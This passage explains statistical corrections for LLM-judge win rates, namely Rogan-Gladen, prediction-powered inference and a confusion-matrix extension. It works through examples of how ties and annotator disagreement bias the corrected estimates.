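Both methods are simplest when every verdict is a win or a loss. Suppose people label 100 pairs as 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses, which is a win rate of 65% if a tie counts as half a win. The judge never declares a tie. It gets every win and loss right but picks the conditioned response in 24 of the 30 tied pairs, so it reports 74%. If the researcher leaves out the ties when estimating the error rates, *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are both 1 and Rogan-Gladen leaves the 74% unchanged. Prediction-powered inference corrects the error if a tie scores 0.5. The human score is then 0.5 lower than the judge's on 24 pairs and 0.5 higher on 6. Over all 100 pairs, the average difference is −9 percentage points, which brings the estimate down to 65%.

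Lee and colleagues extend Rogan-Gladen to more than two outcomes by replacing the two error rates with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each human label. Inverting the table recovers the human shares. With wins, ties and losses, there are six error rates to estimate instead of two, and each label needs enough examples. The method also fails for the judge in the example, because it reports only two shares, which sum to 100% and so cannot determine three human shares. A researcher who counts a verdict as a tie when it changes with the order of the responses has to do so for both the labelled and unlabelled pairs.

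Disagreement among annotators is a deeper problem because both corrections treat the human label as the truth. Suppose the true win rate is 80%, the judge is perfect, and annotators mislabel one pair in ten at random. Their labels will give a win rate of 74%, and both methods will change the judge's accurate 80% to 74%.

Using only the pairs on which annotators agree does not solve this. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* used 1,814 items from MT-Bench, and human judgments were unanimous for only 1,132 of them. Unanimous pairs are probably easier to judge, so estimates of *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> based on them would be too high for the rest.

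When people disagree because they understand achievement differently, the researcher has to decide which human win rate to estimate. For the general principles in the Reflect-Reasoning check, prediction-powered inference would lower the judge's win rate by about 2 points if human wins are counted by majority, but by about 15 if they are counted by individual vote. Lee and colleagues assume that a fixed rule has already settled such disagreements, and suggest that subjective questions may require estimating the whole distribution of human judgments.
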